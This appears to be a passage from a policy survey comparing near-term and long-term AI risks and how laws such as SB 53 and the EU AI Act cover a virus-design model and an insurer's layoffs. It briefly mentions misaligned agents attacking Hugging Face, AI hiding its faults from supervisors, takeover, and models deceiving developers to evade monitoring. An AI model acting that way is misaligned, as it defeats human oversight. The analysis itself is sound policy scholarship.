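- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- Certainty: whether to study effects that people understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to study effects of every size or give priority to very large ones.

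A risk can be certain in this sense and still be unlikely. Astronomers understand asteroid impacts quite well and consider a large one very unlikely in any given century.

The table below places four risks on these dimensions. The placements are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, and Prunkl and Whittlestone did not make them.

| Risk | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
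|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic bias | Current systems | Immediate, but may entrench inequality for decades | High | Serious for the people affected, but rarely deadly |
| Unemployment | Current systems for some jobs, AGI for nearly all | From now to many decades ahead | Moderate for young workers in exposed jobs, low for full automation | Could ruin hundreds of millions of lives |
| AI-assisted bioterrorism | Current systems or somewhat better ones | Possibly soon, with effects that last for years | Fairly low, since models do well on tests but did not clearly help novices in a laboratory | Could kill ten million people or more |
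| AGI takeover | Much more advanced systems | Probably later, and possibly permanent | Low | Could cause extinction |

Only bias and AI takeover fit the labels "near-term" and "long-term" reasonably well. Bioterrorism depends on near-term capabilities but is as extreme as many long-term risks. Research on unemployment can range from measuring the hiring of junior programmers in 2026 to modelling an economy without wages, so two people who study it may have little in common.

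Prunkl and Whittlestone worry most about the lasting effects of systems that already exist, a combination that is easy to miss under the old labels. Injustice from today's algorithms might make inequality irreversible, and software that needs large amounts of data might permanently change what people expect to keep private. Presentists may overlook these effects because they lie in the future, and futurists may overlook them because the systems are too simple. Both can neglect accumulative risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society, for the same reasons.

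### A dispute about different questions

A 2016 dispute shows how two sides can argue about different dimensions of a risk, in this case severity and timing, without noticing. Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, replied in *MIT Technology Review* that experts disagreed, citing survey data that showed few expected superhuman AI soon. Two months later, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in the same magazine that Bostrom's argument does not assume superintelligence is imminent.

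Etzioni's survey was about when capabilities would arrive, while Bostrom's argument was about how bad the outcome could be. Both could be right, since a distant event can still be a disaster. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

The arrival date of superintelligence affects which risks come first only in relation to how long preparation takes. If superintelligence is 40 years away and researchers need 15 years to learn how to control it, they can spend the next 25 on other things, but if they need 50, they are already late. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) make this point in *AI Risk Skepticism* against people who think there is plenty of time. The survey treats the risk as real and most doubts about it as errors, so it is better as a collection of arguments than as a neutral verdict.

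The AI researcher Andrew Ng also questioned feasibility when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said we can't work productively on that problem because we haven't set foot there. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a reply that the comparison would be fairer if we were already planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what we would breathe. The reply explains why we might want to prepare, but Ng doubted whether preparation would achieve anything. That doubt has less force in 2026 than it had in 2015, because researchers can now study misaligned behaviour in working agents. It is still unclear whether what they learn will apply to much more capable systems.

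### Three risks and one budget

An invented example shows how much the rule matters. An agency faces three risks, A, B and C, and can afford to work on only one. Its staff multiply each risk's probability by its harm to get the expected harm, then estimate what percentage of that harm the budget could prevent.

| Risk | Probability | Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Percentage the budget prevents | Harm prevented |
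|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 9 | 20% | 1.8 |
| B | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| C | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The agency's priorities depend on the rule it uses, even when the facts about the risks stay the same. If it ranks the risks by expected harm, the order is C, B, A. If it ranks them by how much harm its budget would prevent, the order is B, A, C. If its scope admits only harms that are more likely than not, only A remains. If it admits only harms of a million or more, only C remains.

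The last ranking is the best guide to spending, because the agency wants to know what its money will achieve. Even if a risk is enormous, spending the next million dollars on it may achieve little if nobody knows how to reduce it. But this ranking also needs the most information, and the least reliable figure in the table is the 0.01 percent for C. C would overtake A at 0.02 percent and come first at 0.06 percent, and nobody can reliably tell these percentages apart for an unprecedented disaster.

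The ranking depends on values as well as estimates. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention that researchers disagree about whether we owe more to people alive today than to future people, and whether we should give priority to those who are worst off. Suppose A falls mainly on poor people and the agency gives harm to them triple weight. Preventing 1.8 units then counts as 5.4, and A comes first. An agency that gave little weight to future people would lower its figure for C, since much of the harm from extinction would be the loss of future lives.

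The risks may also be linked, which the table leaves out. Suppose that B has an 11 percent chance of happening if A happens, and a 1 percent chance if it doesn't. B's overall chance is still 10 percent. If the budget works by making A a fifth less likely, A's chance falls from 90 to 72 percent, and B's falls from 10 to 8.2 percent. Spending on A then prevents 1.8 units of its own harm and 18 units of B's, so A is easily the best choice. A person who thinks job loss makes other disasters more likely could therefore put it first even if they cared only about those disasters.

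### One field or two?

AI safety researchers have often defined their field in terms of catastrophic risk, though more from habit than from argument. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) collects examples. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in 2020 that the field's main concern is that we might build agents much more intelligent than we are, with goals that conflict with ours. A 2024 paper by several prominent AI researchers describes "the AI safety problem" as a threat to humanity's survival or its control over its future.

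Ngo's description can support a reasonable case for a separate field. Controlling a system more capable than its supervisors is an unusual problem because the system might hide its faults, which someone auditing mortgage software doesn't have to consider. If failure could be permanent, people also have to solve the problem before it appears, so institutions that wait for documented harm will start too late.

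The two groups also judge evidence differently. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) suggests that the groups disagree about how probable a danger must be to justify drastic action, and about whether small failures in today's systems reveal anything about future ones. Reviewers who disagree on these points may struggle to choose between grant applications. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes another complaint, that engineers often can't turn calls for justice or inclusivity into changes to a model.

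Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a single field of AI safety. They count a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. These harms include bias, invasions of privacy and economic harms such as job loss, as well as terrorism and harm from autonomous AI. The definition doesn't cover everything in AI ethics, because someone who asks what makes an algorithm's power over people legitimate isn't necessarily trying to reduce harm.

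One argument against defining AI safety by catastrophe is that the definition describes the field poorly. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and the results apply to harms of all sizes. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both were in the text it learned from. If two laboratories run similar experiments on removing unwanted behaviour, and only one describes its work as preparation for superintelligence, it makes little sense to say that only that laboratory is doing safety research.

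Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the definition leads to more harm. Projects on present harms automatically get lower priority, and politicians who want advice on AI safety don't consult the people who study those harms. Companies can talk about distant dangers while resisting rules on the products they already sell. They therefore recommend that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that both kinds of research share conferences and journals.

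They answer the worry that a single field would give catastrophic risks too little priority. Work on catastrophes would still come first, but only when it did the most to reduce harm, and they suspect that other work would often do more.

This answer is less convincing than their other arguments, because it assumes that the field could recognise the most useful work. In the example, an agency that knew all the percentages would be right to choose B. A real agency doesn't know them, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that work on existing systems is much easier to assess. A committee that must justify its grants might keep choosing risks like A, where it can demonstrate a 20 percent improvement. A separate budget for catastrophic risks is one way to protect work whose benefits are hard to prove, but it also protects work that has no benefits, and an outsider may find it hard to distinguish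 the two.

A funder could set aside part of its budget for speculative risks without treating the people who study them as a separate profession. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for shared conferences and methods and for mixed expert panels doesn't depend on their view of which risks should come first.

### Agreement on policy without agreement on reasons

Some writers would rather get the two sides to cooperate than settle the dispute. Baum has suggested looking for co-benefits. A policy that makes society more resilient to future catastrophes often does some good now, so people can support it for different reasons. Better disease monitoring, for instance, would help against both ordinary flu and engineered viruses.

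Stix and Maas borrow a similar idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do and leave aside why. It suits urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments adopted without agreeing on where rights come from.

They use historical cases to argue that experts lose influence when they are divided. In 2003 a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of nanotechnology, and the field missed a chance to involve politicians in its responsible development. By contrast, scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. The third case is a 1975 conference on the risks of genetic engineering.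 Three cases can't establish a general rule, and the opponents of missile defence were also helped by both superpowers coming to want a treaty.

Stix and Maas name four areas where the two sides could work together:

- norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse;
- international rules on military AI;
- protection of public debate from AI-generated disinformation;
- protection of people from opaque systems that shape their behaviour and values.

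People focused on present harms may worry about companies that use AI to manipulate their customers, while those focused on long-term risks may worry that a future government will use the same methods to entrench its values permanently. Both groups would support a law requiring AI systems that can be used this way to be open to inspection.

Unemployment isn't on the list, though Stix and Maas mention job automation among the effects that could grow as AI improves. Both sides could easily agree that companies should report how many jobs they automate. They might not agree on a basic income, which would satisfy someone worried about poverty but not someone worried that people will lose their political leverage.

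Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can break down without warning, because nobody has established how far they extend. Suppose both sides persuade a government to test AI models before release, but it can run only ten tests per model. They must then decide how many tests will look for bias and how many will check whether the model can help with biological weapons, which revives their original dispute. An agreement can also be so vague that it commits nobody to anything, as with a promise to develop AI responsibly. Stix and Maas see these agreements as a stopgap and don't want the two communities to merge, partly because a variety of approaches is good for science.

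### The claim that extinction talk is a distraction

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) explains how attention to future risks might distract politicians from present ones. They could in theory deal with both, but they have limited time, money and political capital. O'Shaughnessy points to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which applied only to models more powerful than any then available. This largely spared the companies from answering for products already on the market. Sam Altman similarly told Congress that his proposed licensing scheme was not meant for what current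 models could do.

O'Shaughnessy also worries that fear of superintelligence might persuade governments to adopt costly policies, such as licences that small companies can't afford. He worries too that it might move decisions to national security bodies and the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little say.

A more recent version of the argument, in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), is that governments should put visible harms such as job displacement first because neither self-improving AI nor strategic misalignment has appeared after sixty years of research. The attack on Hugging Face has weakened this argument, since misaligned agents planned and carried it out together. The agents did not try to improve themselves, though, and the argument that job loss deserves attention now doesn't depend on takeover being impossible.

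Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that the scarcity is an illusion, because work on making AI safe would help with many of the problems that critics want to put first. This is plausible for some technical research, but much less so for a legislator's time or a foundation's annual budget, which are limited.

### What happened when people read about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests part of the claim with three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI. Another read about immediate risks, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York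 Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate risks, those who read about it should rate these risks lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings. The researchers adjusted their results because they tested many hypotheses, which makes some false positives likely.

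| Rating of immediate risks | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant after adjustment |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after adjustment | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline after adjustment | +0.11, not significant |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the critics, and the larger third study did not replicate it. Its figures imply that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk, by 0.28 points out of five in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Even so, participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

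*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from a message test with 1,063 respondents. The results supported the idea that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Campaigners who fear extinction may therefore have good reason to talk about unemployment.

The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites Hoes and Gilardi's result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is too strong a conclusion, because the participants read a handful of headlines once and answered straight away, so the study can't show what years of coverage do. They also rated each risk separately, so they could worry about all of them without having to choose between them.

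Legislators and funders, however, have to divide limited time and money between risks. A committee that can hold ten hearings on AI a year might devote all ten to bias and jobs, then give six of them to superintelligence after a wave of news about extinction. Its members may be just as worried about bias as before, and say so in a survey, but present harms would have lost six of their ten hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, draws the same distinction. The experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

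### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller looked at how researchers divide their limited time between AI safety and AI ethics. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on either subject. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. Pure safety and pure ethics each made up about 45 percent of the 6,442 papers, and just under 10 percent were mixed.

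They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations took place within one camp, compared with about 50 percent if two camps of similar size collaborated at random. Authors from different camps were also harder to connect through shared co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of such pairs were linked, compared with 21.5 percent when the camp labels were shuffled at random.

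Other results are less striking than they look. Roytburg and Miller stress that contact between the camps depends on a small elite, since the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the camps. But with shuffled labels the figure was still 86.4 percent, so nearly all of this concentration arises because a few people write papers with many others, as in most sciences. Also, 51 percent of the authors they mapped count as mixed, which doesn't suggest two closed camps, although an author needs only one mixed paper to get that label.

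The method may also exaggerate the divide, because sorting papers by vocabulary can put similar work in different camps. Ethics researchers tend to write about "transparency" and safety researchers about "interpretability", but Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that both words concern understanding opaque models. They also concede that defining the fields differently could change the numbers, and that co-authorship misses other kinds of influence, such as reading each other's work.

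A gap between two groups doesn't show that one takes resources from the other. Cardiologists and dentists seldom write papers together, but that doesn't mean work on heart disease takes resources from work on tooth decay. The study also provides little evidence about job loss, because the economists who study it mostly publish outside these conferences.

The separation may still affect what researchers believe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it can't show whether learning about the arguments makes people worry or whether only people who already worry learn about them.

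### Money and laws

There is little direct evidence on whether talk of extinction leads institutions to neglect present harms. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which is critical of the case for existential risk, lists signs that policymakers and donors now give that risk weight, including the British government's 2023 international summit, more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute, and SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed. These examples show that extinction risk has gained money and attention, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to research on bias or help for laid-off workers.

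Some evidence points the other way. In November 2023, some months after public interest in extinction had peaked, ten American foundations announced plans to give more than $200 million to work on AI's present harms. State politicians in the United States also seem to have paid little attention to AI with its own goals. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state AI committees with research on how people interact with computers. Risks from AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human values appeared in 48 percent of the research papers and in none of the committee reports. Misinformation appeared in 46 percent of the papers and 44 percent of the reports. A presentist could be reassured by the same lack of attention that a futurist might call neglect. The number of reports that mention a risk is only a rough guide to how seriously legislators take it.

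Present harms may go unaddressed for reasons unrelated to concern about extinction. *Brainrot* (2026) examines why companies and academics work on some AI risks and overlook others, such as addiction and the loss of skills. Companies prioritize harms that the law already covers, such as discrimination, and harms that affect their profits. Harms that are hard to identify or measure get less attention. If this is right, a company that ignored its customers' loss of skills would probably have done so even if nobody had mentioned superintelligence.

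A better test would measure changes in funding. Researchers could match foundations that began to fund work on catastrophic AI risk in 2023 with similar foundations that didn't, and compare their grants for work on bias and employment before and after that year. If those grants fell in the first group and held steady in the second, the critics would have evidence of distraction in funding, where it matters most. The same method would work for parliamentary committees, using hearings instead of grants.

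## How have laws, institutes and companies drawn the line?

People who draft a law have to specify which systems and harms it covers, while researchers can leave open which AI risks belong together. Two invented cases make it easier to compare what different laws cover.

In one hypothetical case, a small biotechnology company trains a model on genetic sequences. The model can't write an email, but it can redesign a virus to make it more harmful. Training takes 5 × 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications, the usual unit for measuring how much computing went into a model). In the other case, an insurer lays off 200 of the 400 people in its California office and gives their work to a general-purpose model, which works as the insurer intended.

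The biology model is narrow AI that might contribute to a catastrophe, and the insurer causes unemployment by using general-purpose AI. Neither case fits the usual shorthand, which links catastrophe to AGI and unemployment to narrow AI.

### A biology model that can't write an email

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories wrote that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. They defined the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Both kinds of system have to match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. A narrow model that redesigns viruses better than any chatbot would meet that condition,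 and the signatories named biotechnology as a field that especially concerned them. The declaration only commits governments to cooperate, so it places no duty on a biotechnology company that builds such a model.

Most later rules start from generality instead. One example is the expert review that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, whose second edition covers only general-purpose AI. That edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), still includes biology in two ways. It counts a "biological foundation model" as general-purpose if people can adapt it to a wide variety of scientific tasks within biology, which stretches the word "general" quite far. It also discusses narrower tools, partly because general-purpose agents can now operate them. The company's model would count as general-purpose if the company could also adapt it to design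 enzymes and vaccines. Otherwise, the report would treat it as a narrower tool.

California's SB 53 leaves less room for argument. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, effective 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "foundation model" must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It is a "frontier model" only if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is 200 times what the company used, so its model is not a frontier model, whether or not a collection of genomes counts as "broad" data.

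President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with this problem by setting two thresholds. Companies had to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The company's model exceeds this lower threshold fivefold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California's legislators did not include the lower threshold in SB 53.

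The EU's AI Act regulates some AI by its use and some by the type of model. Its strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), these are models with a high impact on society, judged by criteria such as training compute and number of users. The Act presumes such an impact if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. As a rough test, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

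The biology model passes the first half of that test but fails the second because it produces genetic sequences. The Act also doesn't list virus design as a high-risk use, and it exempts AI built solely for scientific research. The Act's main duties therefore almost certainly don't apply to the company.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | The biology model, at 5 × 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | Five times the threshold |
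| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10²³ | Above the threshold, but with the wrong kind of output |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | One twentieth of the threshold |
| SB 53, frontier models | 10²⁶ | One two-hundredth of the threshold |
| US order of 2023, all other models | 10²⁶ | One two-hundredth of the threshold |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework take a more suitable approach, setting thresholds for what a model can do rather than how much computing went into it. OpenAI, for example, rates a model High if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", as Bengio and colleagues report. This test would be a good way to catch the virus model if OpenAI had built it. But a framework binds only the company that wrote it, and the biotechnology company hasn't written one.

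SB 53 requires such frameworks only from frontier-model developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. The last duty would apply to a change like Anthropic's rewording of its higher biological threshold, if that change is material. The law leaves each company to define the capability thresholds.

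### An insurer that replaces half its staff

The Bletchley Declaration lists employment among the areas of daily life where AI is already used, and says that AI poses significant risks there. It also mentions fairness, privacy and bias, but not unemployment. Its agenda for joint work is about frontier AI, so job losses from narrow AI are at most in the background.

Bengio and colleagues give job loss its own chapter, even though they narrowed their 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Labour may fit the narrower focus because, as they explain, many disagreements among economists are about how capable future models will become. Their review makes no policy recommendations, so it covers the insurer only as something to study.

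The International AI Safety Reports class effects on jobs as a "systemic risk", but the 2025 edition warned that the EU uses the term differently. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers who sign it must also look for other risks to society. One of them might therefore examine mass unemployment, but two hundred layoffs at an insurer would be far too few to qualify.

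The AI Act treats employment as a high-risk area, which covers AI that helps an employer decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss. If the insurer uses software to choose the 200 people who leave, that software is high-risk, but the software that does their work afterwards is not high-risk on that ground.

California's legislators drew the same distinction in SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. The law does not apply if managers at the insurer automate claims and close the claims department, because no automated system has made a decision about any employee. It probably does apply if they score their staff with software and dismiss the lowest 200.

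Under SB 947, an insurer that relies mainly on a software score to dismiss employees must have a person corroborate each decision, for instance from personnel files or colleagues' reviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, they must disregard the score. The reviewer may also use the data that produced the score, which weakens the check. The insurer must tell each dismissed employee that it relied mainly on software and that a person reviewed the decision. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so 200 unreviewed dismissals might cost $100,000 if each counts as one violation. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier draft would have let workers sue for damages, but the final law leaves enforcement to officials.

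A companion law, SB 951, comes closest to covering the insurer. California already requires 60 days' notice when a workplace that has employed 75 or more people lays off 50 or more within 30 days. According to a California State Assembly analysis, employers did not specifically have to disclose when AI was the reason. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer must state how many of the layoffs are substantially due to automation, which tasks machines will take over and what type of system is responsible. The state will publish summaries. The insurer would have to send this notice but could then lay off all 200 people.

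The law doesn't cover smaller or slower layoffs. A firm that replaces 40 of its 80 employees has also replaced half its staff, but it falls below the threshold. The insurer could avoid the Californian duty by laying off 40 people at a time, five weeks apart.

An early version of the bill was much stronger. It would have required employers to give 90 days' notice before technology displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). For the firm of 80, the threshold would have been 20 workers. Workers at larger employers would also have had first claim on the employer's other jobs, and any employer that stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI would have had to tell the state.

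The most serious omission may be the duty to report on hiring. In the American payroll records, young people's employment in exposed jobs fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them, and a count of layoffs would miss most of that decline. The final law only calls for the state's employment department to report on the subject by January 2028.

SB 53 excludes the insurer several times over. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

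- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The threshold of 50 casualties is low compared with Sotala and Yampolskiy's threshold of 10 million. The definition's other requirements exclude more harms than the threshold does. If a million people each lost a job that paid $50,000 a year, they would lose $50 billion in wages in the first year. The definition still wouldn't cover this, because lost wages aren't damage to property, a million layoffs aren't a single incident, and replacing workers isn't one of the listed acts.

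Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks don't treat job loss as a danger that calls for safeguards either. Both companies watch for models that can do the work of AI researchers, and such a model may trigger stronger precautions. Their concern is that automated research would speed up AI development, not that researchers would lose their jobs.

Biden's order was unusual in addressing both cases. Besides setting the biological threshold, it called for federal reports on AI's effects on the labour market and on how agencies could support displaced workers. It did not restrict the insurer.

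### How the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

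Kyle (2025) explained the new name in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that it described the work better and matched what the public expected of such a body. He also wrote that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that Britain could not take advantage of AI without dealing with its risks. He added that his own department was already addressing bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

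People disagreed about whether the institute's remit had narrowed. When the government launched it in November 2023, it promised to explore every kind of risk, from social harms such as bias to a complete loss of control. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* therefore calls the new focus a significant departure. But a government spokesperson said that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). In a written statement to UK Parliament, Kyle likewise said the new name better matched the priorities the team had always had.

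Both accounts may be accurate, since an institute can have a broad mandate on paper and work on only part of it. The change then has little immediate effect, but it removes the expectation that the institute will ever take up the rest. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies AI and society, objected on these grounds in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, warning that a range of harms might go unaddressed and that it was unclear who else would deal with them. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* carries what seems to be a fuller version of his statement, which mentions the need to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment.

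The announcement doesn't mention unemployment, so the insurer is outside the institute's stated focus. The biology model is within it, since Kyle told the institute to test models wherever they come from, whether open or closed. Loss of control also stayed in the remit. Kyle wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from the people who misuse them, and that Britain could not afford to ignore this. The new remit therefore separates security from social harms, but not general AI from narrow AI.

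### The answers side by side

| Instrument | Biology model | Insurer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Yes, if its abilities match the frontier's | Mentions employment but not job loss | Political statement without legal force |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes, as a general-purpose model or as a tool | Yes, as a subject of study | Advisory |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Not in its stated focus | Operating |
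| US order of 2023 | Yes, with a duty to report | Only through studies of the labour market | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Almost certainly not | No | Applies |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No | Only software that helps choose who leaves | Does not apply yet to employment |
| EU Code of Practice | Almost certainly not | Not a named risk | Voluntary |
| SB 53 | No | No | In force |
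| SB 947 | No | Only if software drives the choice of who leaves | Starts on 1 July 2027 |
| SB 951 | No | Yes, with a duty to give notice | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks | Only if one of these companies builds it | No | In use, but each company can revise its own |

The start dates of the two California employment laws come from National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

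The only AI rules in the table that are binding in December 2026 are SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and they cover neither case. The insurer must still give 60 days' notice of its layoffs under California's older law, and making a biological weapon is a crime whatever tools a person uses. But no AI-specific rule in force requires the biotechnology company to test its model before releasing it, or the insurer to disclose that AI is the reason for its layoffs.

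### Reasons for a narrow scope, and what it costs

One reason for a narrow scope is expertise. Bengio and colleagues argue that careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report complements other efforts, such as a United Nations scientific panel. The British institute can make a similar case, because people skilled at testing whether a model can hack a network don't necessarily know much about discrimination in hiring.

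This division of labour works only if somebody competent takes on the harms left out. Bengio and colleagues and the British institute both set bias aside, and both could point to another body that was supposed to handle it. To judge whether the arrangement works, a reader would need to look at the budgets and staff of those other bodies, not the remit of the body that narrowed its scope.

Enforceability is a stronger reason to use a compute threshold. A developer can count operations before it starts training, but it can't know whether a model will have dangerous abilities until it tests the trained model. SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the law's definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders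 can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria and at least fairly well on the third.

Compute is only a proxy for danger, however, and it becomes a less accurate one over time. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, far below California's present threshold. The annual review could lower the threshold, but it would then also cover many harmless models.

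I also doubt that enforceability justifies leaving out biology models. The 2023 order's threshold for them was as easy to apply as the general one. A better argument for omitting it is that it would have covered university laboratories and medical research. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a difficult choice, since the same abilities serve both medicine and weapons, and most biological tools are already open-weight. Leaving these tools alone also carries risks. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent, or about 11, had any safeguards.

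In the findings at the start of SB 53, legislators also wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Newsom raised the burden on business when he vetoed an earlier bill on automated dismissal in October 2025. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports his complaint that the bill would impose notification duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". It would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments as well as dismissal, and contractors as well as employees.

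Narrower bills have also become law in California where broader ones failed. Governor Newsom vetoed the broad bill on automated decisions and signed the narrower SB 947 a year later. SB 951 lost most of its duties before it reached him. He also signed SB 53 after vetoing its stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower" and describes its approach as very light-touch. Even if these laws cover too little, Newsom might not have signed broader ones.

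### Risks that fall between the instruments

Slow harms are the hardest to classify. SB 53 counts only damage from a single incident, so it doesn't cover accumulative risk or gradual disempowerment, however large they become. Bengio and colleagues have a much wider scope, but even they divide the subject among three chapters. The chapter on loss of control is about AI systems that actively undermine control. A chapter on human autonomy covers part of passive loss of control, where people come to rely on AI for important decisions. A third chapter covers job loss. Readers have to combine the three to see the route from unemployment to loss of control that Sotala describes.

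Near misses can also go unreported under SB 53, which requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, and a third involves harm from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The fourth occurs when a model, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

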